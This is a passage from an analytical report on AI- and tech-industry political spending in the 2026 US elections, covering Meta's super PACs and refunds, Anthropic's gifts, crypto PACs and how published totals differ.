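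Supporting incumbents makes sense for a company with business before the legislature, because most incumbents win and the company will have to deal with the winner. Spending on an open seat gives it more influence over the result without the risk of angering a sitting legislator. Trying to remove an incumbent is the riskiest choice, because if the attempt fails, the company has an enemy in office.

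In addition to its election spending, Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010, Piedmont Exedra reported. The legislature had more than 50 bills to regulate AI before it in the session that began in December 2024. Meta's lobbyists could try to amend those bills while its political committees tried to influence who would vote on future bills.

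### The $25 million refund

The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August 2026. The California committee returned another $3 million in August. The New York Times reported the refunds on 16 October. A Meta spokesperson called them "adjustments" but declined to explain further, according to Anastasakos.

After the refunds, the four committees kept $40 million of Meta's money. They spent at most that amount of it, and possibly much less. The national committee gave back almost half of its $45 million, while the California committee gave back only 15 percent of its $20 million. Meta evidently cut its plans for other states much more sharply than those for its home state.

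The refunds came soon after Leading the Future's costly campaign against Bores ended on 23 June, as anger about data centres grew over the summer. Meta may have decided that its support was becoming a liability for candidates. Greg Brockman cancelled his second gift to Leading the Future only at the end of September, so Meta was not following his example.

Another possible explanation is that Meta had given the national committee more than it could use. The two affiliates had spent less than 40 percent of their money by the end of March, after the Texas and Illinois primaries. Many of the races that interested Meta were primaries in safe seats, and most of those were over by August. California still had important legislative contests in November, which might explain why the California committee kept more. This explanation fits the figures better than the first, although both could be true.

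Meta has not said whether public opposition affected the decision, which races it dropped, or whether it used the returned money for other political work. If it gave some of the money to an advocacy group that keeps its donors private, the public might never find out.

The refunds also show how much control a sole donor has. Meta could scale back a national political operation without any other funder's agreement, whereas Leading the Future still had its other donors when Brockman withdrew.

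### One company and a coalition

Leading the Future has to find causes its donors share. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, its backers include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to The Texas Tribune. A single national standard for AI suits such a group because it would help most AI developers. Meta, by contrast, can pursue policies that help it at other companies' expense, such as making app stores responsible for checking users' ages.

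*Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, an article from The Verge, contrasts Meta's super PAC with those of the crypto industry, which were coalitions whose funders would all benefit from a friendly law. It also contrasts Meta, which was spending company money, with Elon Musk, who spent over $235 million of his own money in 2024 and did not have to answer to shareholders. In practice, Meta's shareholders have little power to object, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The title also overstates Meta's rivalry with other AI companies in California, where Meta and Google fund a committee together.

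Leading the Future campaigns on AI policy, while Meta's list of political interests also includes privacy, children's safety, competition, economic growth and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A state legislator who opposes Meta on frontier AI might still be useful to it on data centre taxes, which may help explain Meta's choices in Illinois.

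Meta's approach was also less confrontational. Its known spending in the three states supported candidates, and it ran nothing comparable to the campaign against Bores. Its Texas group openly used the company's name, filing its reports as "Forge the Future Project with Meta", whereas voters can't tell from the names Think Big and American Mission who funds them.

But Meta's money may still have intimidated politicians. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that technology money has "a chilling effect" on legislators who worry that companies will use it against them later. Meta's California committee kept $17 million after its refund, enough to worry a legislator when a few hundred thousand dollars might decide their race. Leading the Future sought this effect on legislators more openly in New York.

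### Did they support the same people?

Texas offers the best comparison because both operations spent there before the same primaries. American Mission's candidates were all running for Congress, while Forge the Future supported Hancock and eleven candidates for the state legislature. Both supported only Republicans, but they had no races in common.

The same division appears elsewhere, though less clearly. Leading the Future also worked in some state politics, including Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. In Texas, Illinois and California, neither operation targeted any of the other's known candidates. Super PACs may legally share plans, but two groups with different interests could easily have arrived at this division without any agreement.

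MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation* was probably mistaken when it stated in 2025 that Meta had invested "millions" in Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's list of the main contributors in Leading the Future's filings does not include Meta, although it goes down to Perplexity's $100,000. On its own page, Meta said it planned to support state candidates through its California and national committees and did not mention Leading the Future. A gift to Build American AI would be harder to rule out because that group's donors are private, but no evidence of one has emerged.

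## How much did the AI industry put into the 2026 elections?

Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Meta and Anthropic gave about $155 million to political groups for the 2026 elections, not counting what Meta took back. About $115 million of that could pay for election campaigns, because Anthropic's $40 million came with a ban on spending it to influence elections. Published totals for the industry range from $43.3 million to more than $500 million, mostly because researchers count different things.

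### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action campaigns for stronger AI rules and funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. Anthropic is its largest known donor, but most of its money came from elsewhere. On 30 June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. It gave another $20 million in July, bringing the group's total to at least $100 million, so Anthropic's share was probably no more than 40 percent.

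The terms of Anthropic's gifts became clear only in July. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first one in February, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention a ban on election spending. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift in its headline as campaign money. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could "be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local.

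Public First Action could respect that limit and still pay for campaigns with other donors' money. By early November it had given its three super PACs $24.3 million, by Koltai's figures, and those donors had provided at least $60 million. Anthropic's money may still have helped the group's election work indirectly, by paying for research and advertising on policy that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. Politics also can't be the group's main activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on elections.

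Anthropic's staff also gave money without this restriction. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. Amodei and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

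### Innovation Council Action and other pledges

Innovation Council Action, another pro-AI group, pledged $100 million, but there is no public total for its spending. It probably spent far less than that on congressional races. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to White, who runs a tracker called Tech Influence Watch. Leading the Future and Public First spent about $62 million of that. All the other AI groups in the tracker, including some that wanted stricter rules, spent the remaining $17 million or so. Innovation Council Action may have spent more on issue advertising, which the tracker's totals exclude.

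Other groups also fell short of their announced budgets. Fellowship PAC, a crypto group, pledged at least $100 million but had reported only $11 million in receipts when Claypool (2026) examined federal data for Public Citizen in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, but spent about $55 million.

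### Fairshake's larger crypto campaign

The crypto industry spent far more on congressional races than the AI industry did. Fairshake alone spent $154.5 million, and other crypto committees brought the total to about $170 million, according to White. The crypto industry put $64 million into Ohio's Senate race, more than Leading the Future spent in total. Sherrod Brown won that race and returned to the Senate. About half of Fairshake's money went to the losing side, though the crypto industry did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of its $48.5 million backed winners.

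Crypto committees mostly helped Republicans, spending $125.5 million on their side and $45 million on the Democratic side. AI super PACs spent $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, but more than half of the Democratic figure comes from one primary. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, recorded $19.2 million spent for Alex Bores and almost $8.2 million against him. The tracker counts spending against one Democrat in a primary as help for the others, so both sums are included in the Democratic figure. Excluding that race, AI groups spent about $23 million helping Democrats, less than they spent helping Republicans.

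By 2 November, the two industries had both spent money in 32 races, for a combined $135.9 million. In 15 of those races, Defend American Jobs (Fairshake's Republican committee) and Leading the Future's American Mission had both spent money, and they supported the same candidate every time.

White, in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, doubts that this is a coincidence. Besides Josh Vlasto, the two networks share Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive who helped set up Fairshake and is one of the people behind Leading the Future. In Illinois's 2nd District, AI money supported one candidate while crypto money attacked that candidate's opponent, so a voter who noticed only one industry's ads would have underestimated the help the candidate received. The shared staff make joint planning plausible, but two groups looking for business-friendly Republicans would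 often choose the same candidates anyway.

They also share a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz, though Claypool found that the firm's largest gift for 2026 went to Leading the Future. The overlap gives researchers a reason to study the two industries together, but a combined total is a poor measure of AI spending because most of the money comes from crypto.

### The published estimates

Several researchers counted crypto and AI money together. The Nation (2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had amassed more than $321 million, while Duong (2026), of Americans for Financial Reform, added up spending by eight of the largest. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, followed 17 committees in *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), using federal and IRS records. The $526.6 million in the table comes from an October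 version of White's *Tech Influence Watch*.

| Source | Data up to | Total | What it counts | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claypool | 31 March 2026 | $60 million | Corporate gifts to federal super PACs | Big Tech and AI companies, without individual donors |
| The Nation | May 2026 | More than $321 million | Money amassed by super PACs | Crypto and AI |
| The Tech Oversight Project | 12 June 2026 | More than $237 million raised, $54 million spent | Money raised and spent by 17 committees | Technology companies and executives, in federal and state politics |
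| WYSU, citing OpenSecrets | Mid-July 2026 | $43.3 million | Spending on congressional races | AI-focused super PACs |
| Duong | 28 July 2026 | More than $100 million | Spending by eight super PACs | Crypto and AI |
| Campaign Legal Center | September 2026 | More than $180 million | Gifts to super PACs and groups with private donors | AI companies, executives and investors |
| White | 12 October 2026 | $526.6 million | Political contributions | Crypto and AI companies and people |
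| White | 3 November 2026 | $79 million | Spending for or against congressional candidates | AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate |

Super PACs had to file their post-election reports with the FEC by 3 December, covering activity up to 23 November. All the estimates in the table predate those reports, so they may miss late bills and refunds.

### Why the totals disagree

The biggest difference between estimates is whether they count money given or money spent. On 12 October, White's tracker showed $526.6 million in contributions from the two industries, $352.2 million held by their committees and $182.6 million spent on federal elections. White warns readers not to add these figures together because they cover the same money at three stages. Estimates also depend on their date, as spending had reached about $250 million by election day, three weeks later.

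When White launched the tracker, the committees it covered had $269.5 million in new contributions and $70.5 million left over from the 2024 election cycle. The leftover money must have been almost entirely the crypto industry's, because Leading the Future and Public First did not yet exist in 2024.

The usual $125 million figure for Leading the Future probably counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice. Claypool's analysis supports a lower total of $75.1 million in contributions to the super PAC, two-thirds of it from the firm.

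Transfers between committees cause the other kind of double counting. Public First Action gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which had passed on $4.3 million to the network's two partisan super PACs by early November. Adding up the receipts of all four groups could therefore count some dollars three times. The Tech Oversight Project would have had the same problem with its 17 committees unless it removed transfers. Its June total also came before Meta's refunds, so if it included all $65 million of Meta's gifts, it counted $25 million that has since been refunded.

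Federal data leave out state committees and many gifts to advocacy groups. Claypool acknowledges that his $60 million figure excludes Meta's $65 million for state politics and Anthropic's first $20 million. He also counts only companies, so he leaves out the Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future. When an advocacy group funds a super PAC, FEC records may name only the group. For example, they show that $24.3 million came from Public First Action, but not who gave Public First Action the money.

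Researchers also have to decide which gifts count as AI money. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, which works on far more than technology policy. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, had given $85.2 million when White launched the tracker, and Jeff Yass, a TikTok investor and conservative donor, had given $83.8 million. White includes both men because of their business interests, which makes sense for a study of technology billionaires' political influence. But much of their money would probably have gone to Republicans even if nobody had proposed an AI law.

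Anthropic poses a different problem because it is a leading AI company that pays for a campaign to regulate AI companies. It says effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. White is sceptical and argues that such efforts often put competitors at a disadvantage. Anthropic's money belongs in a total for the AI industry, but not in a total for the campaign against regulation. The choice of total makes a large difference because about a quarter of White's $79 million went to supporting Bores, who wanted stricter rules.

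It is unclear how Campaign Legal Center reached its total of more than $180 million. It says the money came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and individuals such as Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. It may have added the $125 million figure for Leading the Future to Anthropic's $40 million, which makes $165 million and would leave about $15 million from others. But $75 million for Leading the Future, $40 million from Anthropic and Meta's original $65 million also add up to $180 million. The estimate could therefore be $50 million too high, or it could be a sound count of money given before refunds.

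### Working out one total

The next table shows this report's own calculation, not a published estimate. It starts with the figures most often quoted for the largest donors and subtracts money that was counted twice, restricted or left unspent.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the $125 million reported for Leading the Future, the $40 million Meta's committees kept and Anthropic's $40 million | | $205 million |
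| Count Andreessen Horowitz's gift only once | −$50 million | $155 million |
| Leave out Anthropic's restricted gifts | −$40 million | $115 million |
| Leave out what Leading the Future had not spent | −$20 million | $95 million |

By the best measure, these donors gave $155 million to political groups, of which $115 million could go to campaigns. Leading the Future and Meta's committees spent at most $95 million, including staff and other running costs. They may have spent much less, because Meta's committees may not have used all of their $40 million.

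The $155 million total excludes transfers between affiliated committees. Leading the Future sent $40 million to its two main affiliates, and Meta's national committee sent $5.5 million to its own affiliates. Including these transfers would count the same money twice and raise the total to about $200 million.

Counting both sides of the regulation debate would add the $24.3 million that Public First Action gave its super PACs and the $2.2 million from Amodei and the other Anthropic employees, raising the upper limit on spending from $95 million to about $122 million. Most of Public First Action's donors are unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $24.3 million came from people in the AI industry.

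### What federal totals miss in California

None of these calculations includes California Leads, a super PAC that Google and Meta fund for legislative races. Each company gave it $5 million in 2025, and the venture capital firm SV Angel was the only other donor, according to Route Fifty (2026). The committee had just over $9.5 million at the end of that year and later spent $17 million, so it must have raised at least $7 million more in 2026.

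Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, including more than $25 million in contributions to 44 committees. Most of that money went to its own California committee and California Leads. Big technology companies together spent $39 million on the state's politics that year (CalMatters, 2026), so Meta accounted for about three-quarters of the total.

Technology companies and investors spent much more in 2026, at least $50 million on legislative races, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). That is almost two-thirds of White's $79 million total for AI super PAC spending on Congress, which does not include it. The largest share, $24 million, came from Grow California. Its main funders are the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, so its spending belongs in a total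 for the technology industry but not clearly in one for AI.

In an October analysis of state filings, Johnson and Kimelman found that Google, Meta and other technology interests had supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in the legislative races. Technology interests wholly or partly funded five of the ten biggest-spending committees. Total spending on the races had passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024.

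Wolffe's figures suggest a larger share. Grow California and California Leads alone made 30 percent of independent expenditures in the legislative races, which implies total independent expenditures of about $137 million, and $50 million would be more than a third of that. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Johnson and Kimelman give a minimum and measured donations to the groups, while Wolffe measured their spending. Some of the groups may also have raised money for other contests.

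In an Assembly primary in Orange and Los Angeles counties, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promoting Mark Pulido, a more moderate Democrat. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. The $9.2 million total was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, who was running for a much more powerful office. Briceño, whose own polling had put her well ahead of Pulido in April, blames the spending for her defeat.
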